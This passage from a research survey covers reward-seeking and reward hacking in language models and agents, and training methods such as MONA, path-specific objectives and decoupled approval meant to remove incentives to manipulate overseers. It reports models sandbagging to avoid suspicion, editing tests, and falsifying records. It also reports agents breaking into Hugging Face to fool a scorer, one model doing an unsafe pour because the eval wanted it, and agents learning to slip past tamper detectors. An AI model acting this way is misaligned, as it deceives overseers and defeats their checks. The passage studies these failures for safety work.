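| Early o3 checkpoint | Breaks it in 40% of runs | Breaks it in 24% of runs |
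| Late o3 checkpoint | Breaks it in 87% of runs | Breaks it in 9% of runs |

The late checkpoint behaved much like the idealised reward-seeker. Going from copy B's beliefs to copy A's multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. In the test about falsifying records, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

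The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The difference between the copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

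Copy B of the late checkpoint nearly meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. It usually gave up the task, which it believed the leadership wanted done, to do what it believed the grader would reward. But a model might value keeping a promise for reasons other than reward, and the documents had just reminded it of honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also used 14 programming tests to study four o3 checkpoints on preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over the tests, the tendency to side with the grader rather than with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew during training. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little. The researchers concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning, which gives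 a model more chance to recall them, explained why later checkpoints sided with the grader more.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that a program scored by running tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's style in short Python programs followed the grader's preference. After Redwood's training, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

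The implanted documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change how it writes loops to suit the grader, so something more general must have changed, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood also independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 did.

### How far the results extend

The o3 checkpoints all came from one training run, and none had undergone safety training. Højmark and colleagues didn't apply the method to the released o3, and the results would be hard to predict because alignment training has uneven effects on metagaming. The original gpt-oss-120b is a finished, public model that nobody had trained to cheat for this study, so its gap of 33 points suggests that reward-seeking isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints, although Kimi K2.5 showed almost none.

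The results also varied across tasks. As training progressed, o3 clearly sided with the grader more when tested on short Python problems and in the promise test. The increase was smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a realistic working environment, and on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma. Perhaps those tasks provoke less reward-seeking. But the models also recalled the implanted facts less often in some settings, so a small gap could mean that a model ignores its grader or that it doesn't recall those facts. This is a serious problem for using the method as an audit, because a reassuring result would be hard to trust. It also leaves long, complicated projects mostly untested.

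The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right one. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader.

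Implanting false beliefs in a model may also change how it responds to unrelated requests, and Højmark and colleagues didn't check broadly for this. The documents about one party might have been more convincing than those about another, which would bias the size of a gap. A difference in persuasiveness can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. The increase during training is therefore better established than the level of reward-seeking in any one model.

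The published transcripts are weaker evidence because the researchers selected them by hand. In one, a late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, notes that the tests will fail if it keeps its commitment, and breaks it. In separate tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at one in 39% to 42%. So the checkpoints sometimes aimed an action at a grader without any written reasoning about it.

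### Newer models from other laboratories

Højmark and colleagues review related findings that Anthropic has reported about its Claude models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution so that its score wouldn't look suspicious.

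Most of this evidence shows that models are aware of graders, not necessarily that they tend to obey them. The evidence from Claude Fable 5 goes further. Anthropic found that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Like the experiment with two copies, this one changes something inside the model and measures the effect, but it is less specific because suppressing one representation could also disrupt others that the model needs for honest work.

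Tests of cheating from later in 2026 are consistent with both habits and reward-seeking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which two automated judges agreed that the agent had hacked its reward. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent's text identified a specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 42.7%, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Many agents therefore knew in some sense what they were doing, but an agent can know that a method is a shortcut without having any belief about who will score the result.

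*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a test of leading coding models, excluding OpenAI's, on hard, unfamiliar problems in an environment designed to prevent cheating. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, most often on the hardest problems. The researchers think the models learned this habit in training environments where answers were available and keep it where they aren't. Turner and Ringer would predict such a habit. But a model that isn't sure whether the answer is available may also have good reason to look, so the experiment can't rule out a deliberate attempt to score well.

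Suspecting a test doesn't reliably make models behave better, either. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models on hazardous tasks, including some where they controlled a simulated robot. When their reasoning was visible, the models suspected an evaluation in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion.

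In one episode, a model considered that it should perhaps refuse to pour a liquid, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured it. Its belief about its grader led it to do the unsafe thing.

### An incident driven by the scoring

In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had given the agents a set of cybersecurity tasks, which were not designed as an experiment on reward-seeking. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts,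 including the agents' reasoning.

METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, more than finding answers to the tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached a solution as well as whether they had one, so they looked for ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate. At least 20% clearly expressed interest in tampering with the records they expected the scorer to read. In the cases METR saw, their stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, never a human.

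The belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, and a simpler cheat the agents had already found would have earned a passing score. The agents put an enormous amount of work into getting past a check that existed only in their model of the grader. A fixed habit doesn't easily explain this, because the agents kept adapting their plans to what they thought the grader would do.

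The belief was also reasonable, because the instructions warned agents that they would fail if they used any other method. An agent that mainly wanted to follow its instructions could have reported that the task was impossible, but these agents treated the warning as information about the scorer.

However, the agents didn't act only to maximise their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Many of these agents had little of their budget left, so they may have had little to lose, but agents also said they made these choices to help their peers. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which could explain this.

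METR can't tell from its investigation how common such behaviour is, because it studied only the agents that had joined in, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched on these tasks. It also had no comparison group with a different belief about the scorer. About 95% of the agents involved were an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and METR couldn't question it. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR also had to use Sol to analyse most of the transcripts because there were too many to read. It caught Sol making errors and expects there were others.

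### Is the score the goal or a means to it?

A model might seek a high score for its own sake or to protect something else it wants, for example because it expects developers to retrain it if it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, and their experiment can't distinguish them, because both kinds of model would side with the grader while the grader has power over them. The METR investigation doesn't distinguish them either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model's reasoning about graders may be hard to classify definitively as one or the other.

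The difference is like that between padding a report on a ledger and hiding a faulty objective. Researchers often use the term "schemer" for a model that seeks high scores to protect a longer-term goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect models that just seek high scores rather than schemers. A schemer must also reason that it should seek high scores only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If scoring well always serves that goal during training, this extra reasoning never changes what the model does, so training may let it fade and leave only the score-seeking. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the extra reasoning is separate and that keeping it puts the model at a disadvantage in training, which nobody has shown for current models.

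Neither kind is easy to train away. If a reward-seeker correctly predicts what its grader will reward, it gets full marks on every new example developers add, so training has no error to correct. If it predicts wrongly, training may teach it only what this particular grader rewards.

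## Can training remove the reason to influence the overseer?

An agent can have an exact model of how to steer its overseer and still have no reason to use it, if steering doesn't raise its score. The ledger agent repairs only three errors because the report it writes afterwards will protect its grade. If the overseer instead grades the repairs before the agent writes the report, the agent's model of the overseer is unchanged, but leaving the other nine noticeable errors now loses it 9 points and saves only 4.5 in effort, so it repairs all 12.

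Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. At step *i*, it favours the action *a*_*i* that maximises

*r*(*s*_*i*, *a*_*i*) + E[Σ_(*j*>*i*) γ^(*j*−*i*) *r*(*s*_*j*, *a*_*j*)],

where *s* is the state of the world, *r* is the score and γ sets how much later scores count. An agent trained this way can learn a move that pays off only later, even if it pays off by spoiling a later evaluation. MONA replaces the sum of later scores with a forecast:

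*r*_I(*s*_*i*, *a*_*i*) + *r*_A(*s*_*i*, *a*_*i*).

The first term is the immediate score. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can put a lot of work into this estimate but must not base it on what happens after the agent acts.

The agent can still learn to plan, because when the overseer can see how a step will be useful later, the agent earns approval for it even if it achieves nothing yet. The agent gets no credit for a step whose benefit the overseer can't foresee, whether that step is clever engineering or blocking a camera.

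An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and score, because its action can affect all the later states and, through them, the later scores. Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule for causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately affects, the immediate score and the approval.

The researchers acknowledge that the agent can still gain approval by making a rater expect good results from a single step. The theorem also covers only what the training objective rewards. A model that picked up long-term goals elsewhere, for instance from a character its developers tried to give it, could still carry out a plan that MONA never rewarded.

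### Easy tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary. In their first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each small programming problem, then wrote a program that was graded on those tests. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program earned up to 1 point for the share of tests it passed and lost 0.002 points per character. Since the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

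After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was cheating heavily. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 comes back unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received. A correct program would have passed the same tests and needed only eight more characters, so the hack reduced the length penalty by 0.016 points. The researchers think this penalty made the cheating particularly strong.

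MONA used the same scores but didn't pass the program's score back to the step that wrote the tests. The researchers trained ten models with each method. The MONA models had lower measured scores but wrote programs that did better on good tests kept out of training. Models in both groups tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary method reinforced it.

The second test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the camera ends the episode when it detects one there. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. An honest run of 8 moves would score 0.92, and a hack of 25 moves would score 1.75. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that does the task as intended.

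*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast for neural-network agents using data that the original researchers had released. It also added a pilot in which the approval came from a trained classifier.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
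| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never get far enough to discover it. They started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behavior. The method therefore changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries.

A third test, in which a model screened loan applications, showed the same contrast. A fourth was inconclusive. The researchers expected two bidders to learn to collude across a series of auctions under ordinary training, but the bidders never settled on a way to do it, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. The successful tests are good evidence that MONA works on hacks its designers know about and have built into a small environment. They can't show how often ordinary training produces such hacks elsewhere.

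### The overseer's forecast

The zero in the last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference as approval. The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It mostly failed to deliver even one box, so it had little chance to hack by delivering two. Most of the pilots were also single runs. Heath accepts that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, and that longer training might bring back either competence or hacking.

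Training can sometimes work even when forecasts are imperfect. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval and let the agent optimise over several steps instead of one. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. But even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without hacking at some horizon. In a version of the grid where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its hacks take, so they would have to base the horizon on a low estimate.

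A more accurate forecast isn't always safer, either. The researchers prove that if approval perfectly predicts the future score of the best possible policy, MONA produces an agent with the highest possible score. When the score is flawed, that agent is the one that blocks the camera. The protection therefore depends on the overseer approving what looks useful to them rather than whatever will score well. If an overseer hands the forecasting to a prediction market, traders may notice that a trick will earn a high score and bid up its price without telling the overseer that it's a trick.

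Approval based on real or simulated results has a similar problem. In one experiment, a frozen copy of a model finished the task after each first step, and the copy's score was used as approval for that step. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it quickly learned to coordinate with the copy, and the hacking returned.

MONA therefore conflicts with a natural remedy for flattery. Liang and other researchers have proposed showing overseers a simulation of what an answer leads to before they rate it, so that pleasant but useless advice loses its appeal. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback also rewards multi-step tricks that produce good-looking results. They would rather not base approval on outcomes, and would use other methods against flattery.

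### The price of MONA

An agent that gets no credit for what its overseer can't foresee will miss some good ideas. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. But MONA agents can still do more than copy people. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, a MONA agent provably scores at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best next step at every point and the expert may not.

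In Go, the score is exactly what the designers want, so MONA would only make the agent miss good moves. It makes more sense where the score is unreliable and a bad surprise would do more harm than a good one would help. Developers may still be reluctant to use it. If they can see the hacks that ordinary training produces, they can try less drastic fixes first, and otherwise they will see only that MONA lowers the measured score.

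The MONA paper recommended more monitoring, rather than MONA, for the systems of 2025. It argued that developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 wasn't a catastrophe, but nobody stopped the agents before they entered another company's systems, so relying on monitoring now looks riskier.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A chatbot can flatter a user in one reply, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on the reading task needed only one argument to mislead an evaluator. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that only lists the expected answers to its own tests. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately. If the ledger agent's repairs and report count as one step, it can again repair three errors and steer the overseer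 away from the rest. An agent that can do more in one step needs shorter steps, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short they must be for an agent far more capable than people.

### Ignoring an effect without preventing it

Shortening an agent's planning horizon limits all its long-term planning, even when designers object to only one kind of influence. A news service, for example, may want its recommender to plan ahead to build readers' loyalty but not to change their opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that lets the agent keep planning ahead but stops the unwanted kind of influence from contributing to its score.

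The designers choose a part of the world to protect, such as users' preferences. It should be hard to write a score for and easy to harm on purpose. They then score each action as if the protected part had developed as it would have under a default action. If *Z* is the protected part, *a* the agent's action and *d* the default, the score is *U*(*a*, *Z*_*d*) instead of *U*(*a*, *Z*_*a*). The agent can no longer raise its score by changing *Z*, because the calculation leaves the change out.

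In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers protect the person's position and assume by default that the person stays put, the short path counts as blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long path.

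This agent doesn't intend to move the person, but it doesn't try to keep the person out of the water either. If the person falls in by accident, or one of the agent's occasional random actions pushes them in, the agent takes the short path and collects 10 points.

An agent that tried to prevent any change in a person's position might hold back someone who wanted to swim. Preventing change would be a serious fault when applied to preferences, because a recommender penalised whenever its users' opinions changed would have a reason to hide good arguments from them. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no reason to change its users' opinions or to preserve them, but it may still change them as a side effect of recommending articles the users like.

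The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this property stability, and it is hard to prove. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Political opinions might be stable in this way, since people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. But if the articles that most interest people with a certain outlook also radicalise them, a recommender could do great damage without having any incentive to do so.

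Their own simulation wasn't stable. They used the news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, and protected users' preferences but not their loyalty. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted because simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

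Designers also need to choose correctly what to protect from the agent's influence. Suppose they protect the ledger overseer's attention by scoring the agent as though the overseer had read a neutral report. The agent then repairs the 12 errors this overseer would notice and leaves the eight the overseer would miss. If they instead protect everything the overseer believes about the ledger, neither changing those beliefs nor repairing errors can raise the grade, so the agent repairs nothing.

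Working out what would have happened under the default is also hard. When effects last longer than one step, experiments alone generally can't reveal it, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. A simple approximation is to freeze the protected part at its current value, as some of the rocks-and-diamonds agents do with their settings. A better one is to predict how the protected part would have changed under a trusted policy. For a person's opinions, this requires a good model of the person, which includes some of the same knowledge that makes manipulation possible.

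### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Feedback is least trustworthy when the action under review has already affected it. The agent could propose each action and wait for a rating before acting, but that would be far too slow for most purposes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get much the same benefit without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

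Suppose an agent can work, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent asks the overseer to rate the action it just took, working gets 1 and pressing gets 10, so training teaches it to press. Now suppose the agent samples the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 points to the rating of either action. Working averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so training favours working. The gap stays at 1 point however often the agent presses.

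In general, the agent receives δ(*k*) + *c*, where δ(*k*) is the honest rating of the action *k* it asked about and *c* is the distortion caused by the action it took. Because the agent draws *k* separately from the action it takes, *c* has the same average for every *k* and doesn't affect how the actions compare on average. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be with honest feedback. For a version based on Q-learning, they prove that the agent ends up ranking actions as the overseer does.

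Both proofs assume that the distortion doesn't depend on the question. Suppose the button adds 10 points only to ratings of button-pressing. If the agent presses with probability *p*, ratings of pressing average 10*p* and ratings of working average 1. Training still favours working if the agent starts out pressing less than 10% of the time, but favours pressing if it starts out pressing more often than that. The researchers suspect that some guarantee still holds when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved one.

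This is a large gap for agents that influence beliefs, because persuasion is usually about something specific. A report that convinces the overseer that short reports are best will raise the rating of short reports, and asking the overseer about a separately drawn action won't cancel out this effect.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a 3D simulation described by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). In most simulations, the agent can't tamper with the channel that delivers its score. REALab instead stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings. The blocks stand for anything that carries feedback in the real world, including a user whose preferences an assistant could change.

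The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and take an apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback was ever more than 10 points away from the true feedback. The approval came from a network trained on true scores, with no penalty added for tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
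|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic training on approval. Agents trained that way didn't go looking for the blocks but did interfere with any they met on the way to the apples. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half. With policy gradients, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, tampering fell to 6%, the same rate as in agents that had nothing to gain by it.

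These averages come from two runs of each method, which agreed closely except under ordinary training. The larger limitation is that the agent couldn't influence how the network giving approval made its judgments. It could only garble a rating after the network had produced it. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about tampering with a channel than about misleading a judge.

Decoupled approval is also harder for the overseer, who has to rate actions that nobody took and whose results nobody saw. The agents took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods had learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the amount of feedback needed might be much smaller.

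### Training against the tampering that people catch

A developer might prefer to detect tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues also tried this, training a network to detect tampering. When they tested the detector on an agent it hadn't seen, it caught every episode that contained tampering. They then used it during training to penalise a new agent and cut its episodes short. That agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Overall, it tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than an agent trained without the detector.

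Farquhar and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with a more capable system. An agent trained to make money discovers that it can email ransomware, and a scanner that checks its outgoing code catches the ransomware. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't reward the compression unless the overseer saw some use for it. But this protection depends on judging the agent's steps by how they look in advance, and developers have strong reasons to consider results as well.

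Christiano has explained why results-based feedback might be unsafe even when tasks are short. Running code is a very good way to find out whether it works, so a company will want to score its coding agent on how the software performs and what users report in the first hour. That rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides its own faults, alters logs or fakes user reports. Each agent needs to mislead people only about its own small task. If many agents do this at once, it becomes harder to use some of them to check the others.

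The company would probably notice some of the tampering weeks later, and the obvious remedy is to add those cases to the training data as examples of what not to do. The agents might then learn not to tamper, or they might learn only to avoid tampering that would be discovered within a few weeks. In the second case, the company has taught them to think further ahead than their tasks required. Christiano adds that selection alone could have this effect. If 95% of systems care only about the present task and get caught, while 5% have longer-term goals and behave well for now, then removing the systems that were caught leaves the 5%.

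Companies have a reason to avoid this, since faked logs and angry users cost them money. But a fix that only hides the problem for longer also stops the immediate losses, and may be cheaper than giving up results-based scores. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, not only as a penalty during training. An agent that has never trained against a detector can't have learned its weaknesses that way. The detector stays informative only if developers don't keep retraining failed systems until one passes.

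## Could a capable AI do without a model of its overseer?

MONA and decoupled approval let an agent keep its knowledge of its overseer but are meant to make that knowledge useless for raising the score. A more direct response is to keep the agent from having the knowledge. The ledger agent, for example, would have repaired every error if it hadn't known which ones the overseer was likely to miss.

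Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's version of this idea. A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out a series of limited commands. A behaviorist genie can understand material objects and technology in any depth, but it can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's behaviorism, which avoided talk of what goes on inside people's heads.

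The restriction would deal with several dangers. The genie couldn't work out how to manipulate its programmers. It also wouldn't commit what Bostrom calls "mind crime" by simulating people in enough detail for the simulations to suffer. If the restriction covered AI minds too, the genie would find it harder to improve itself. Yudkowsky thinks such a system could still be good enough at engineering to change the world, though its designers would have to solve most other safety problems.

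*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a broader case for systems that know little about what people approve of. Its main argument is that audits of such systems are more reliable. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system and people audit the design before it is built. If the AI knows about transit but not about its auditors, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it can also predict their judgement, it may have found a design that only looks good.

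Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the auditors approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI learns what the auditors overlook and gets 90% of its bad designs past them, that chance drops to 51%. Approval is then almost no evidence that a design is good, even though the auditors check as carefully as before.

An audit isn't fully independent of the AI even when the AI has no model of its overseer. Developers who reject a bad design will change the AI and try again, which favours versions whose faults the auditors miss. Even if every version produced bad designs, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one approval. Kumar and Garrabrant still consider this pressure much weaker than an AI's own search for designs that people will approve.

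They also argue that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that knows what people value. Accidentally reversing the sign of a puzzle-solver's objective makes it fail at puzzles, but the same mistake in a system with an accurate model of human preferences could produce an agent that works to frustrate those preferences.

### What such a system would lose

Many useful tasks involve people, and an AI that knows little about people would do those tasks badly or not at all.

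| Task | What the AI has to know about people | Prospects with few human models |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Almost nothing | Good |
| Manufacturing an object atom by atom | Almost nothing, if the specification is exact | Good |
| Designing a transit system | How passengers travel | Possible with a crude model, such as trips per hour |
| Carrying out a vague request | What the speaker meant | Poor |
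| Helping to work out what people value | A great deal | Very poor |

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the tasks in the first two rows don't obviously lead to a better future, because someone still has to decide what to prove or build. People also usually leave things they care about out of the specification, and an AI that can't model people can't fill the gaps. Even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about whoever set it.

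The restriction would be hard to enforce because the designers need a way to recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that people partly affect, such as traffic or electricity demand. Arbital discusses having human monitors approve each new subject, but the AI in its example might propose one every second. At 86,400 decisions a day, monitors who made one mistake in 10,000 would let through eight or nine forbidden subjects daily. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the general problem as "epistemic exclusion", which means building an AI that never learns or wants to learn a particular thing, whatever else it finds out.

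Christiano raised two objections in a comment on the proposal. He thought people would accept such a large loss of usefulness only if the world were very well coordinated and every other reasonable approach had failed. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could control only as long as it didn't think about people. He thought such a system would have a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble some other way.

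Events have supported the first objection. Today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they know a lot about people before anyone gives them a task. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training an AI in a computer-generated virtual world instead, but no leading developer builds its general models that way. The second objection is weaker against the case for independent audits, which only requires an AI that sometimes makes bad designs and gets better at making them look good, not one that turns hostile when it learns about people.

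### What competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have a world model. Some researchers had hoped that a capable agent could manage without one by learning good reactions to each situation.

In their setting, an agent that takes an action in one state of the environment reaches another state with some probability *P*. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

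|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent that always matches the best achievable chance has a δ of zero. If *P* is also 0.5, the bound becomes √(0.5/(*n* − 1)), which is 0.24 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

| True probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Steps *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 101 | 0.10 |
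| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 101 | 0.014 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible can therefore still contain an accurate model, provided its goals are long enough.

The proof extracts the model from a series of choices the agent makes. Suppose the agent has to try an action ten times, and must choose at the start whether to aim for a certain result at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If each try produces the result half the time, "more than 4" succeeds 62% of the time and "at most 4" succeeds 38% of the time, so a perfect agent picks "more than 4". When *r* is 5, the percentages are reversed, so the agent picks "at most 5". An observer who sees the switch can infer that the probability of the result on each try is close to one half.

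Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the whole state and doesn't randomise. Some of these assumptions may matter less than they seem to. When they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

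*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state. The guarantee is looser, with the largest possible error rising from 0.07 to 0.11 for a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps and a probability of 0.5. The failure rate must also be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin at every choice and reveal nothing.

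A purely myopic agent doesn't need a model of its overseer. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only at goals it can reach with its next action, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. The agent needs to know which action is best but not by how much, so it would choose the same action whether its two options succeeded 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%. This is mildly encouraging for short-horizon methods such as MONA, but a language model trained that way would still know about people from its pretraining.

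### Is the overseer part of the environment?

The theorem applies to an overseer only if the overseer's reactions are part of the environment in which the agent pursues its goals. An agent that succeeds at long negotiations with its users must contain a model of how they respond. A program that writes proofs need not contain a model of the person who grades them afterwards, because the environment in the theorem does not include scores.

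Overseers also fit the assumptions badly. An overseer who can shut an agent down permanently creates a state that the agent can't leave, and one who learns from experience doesn't react with fixed probabilities. A designer could treat the overseer's memory as part of the state, but then the agent could never return to an earlier state. The theorem makes it likely that a versatile agent working among people will model them, but it doesn't prove that the agent will model its overseer.

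An agent can't see its overseer's beliefs, which raises a further difficulty. In Cifuentes's extension, the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities. An agent whose goals concern grades has to predict which reports earn high grades, but it doesn't have to know the overseer's beliefs that lead to those grades. Such an agent can still learn to write misleading reports without knowing why they work.

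An agent can fail to learn about rare events even when it can fully observe them. In the last row of the table, the error can be as large as 0.014 for an event with a probability of 0.01, so an agent that treated the event as impossible would be within the bound. For a perfect agent, the same is true of any event with a probability of up to 2/(*n* + 1), or about 2% for goals of 101 steps. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without knowing that its overseer audits one report in a hundred. It might also miss a rare weakness, such as that of the overseer in an earlier example, who overrated one plan in 10,000. The theorem guarantees knowledge of something that rare only for goals of about 20,000 steps or more.

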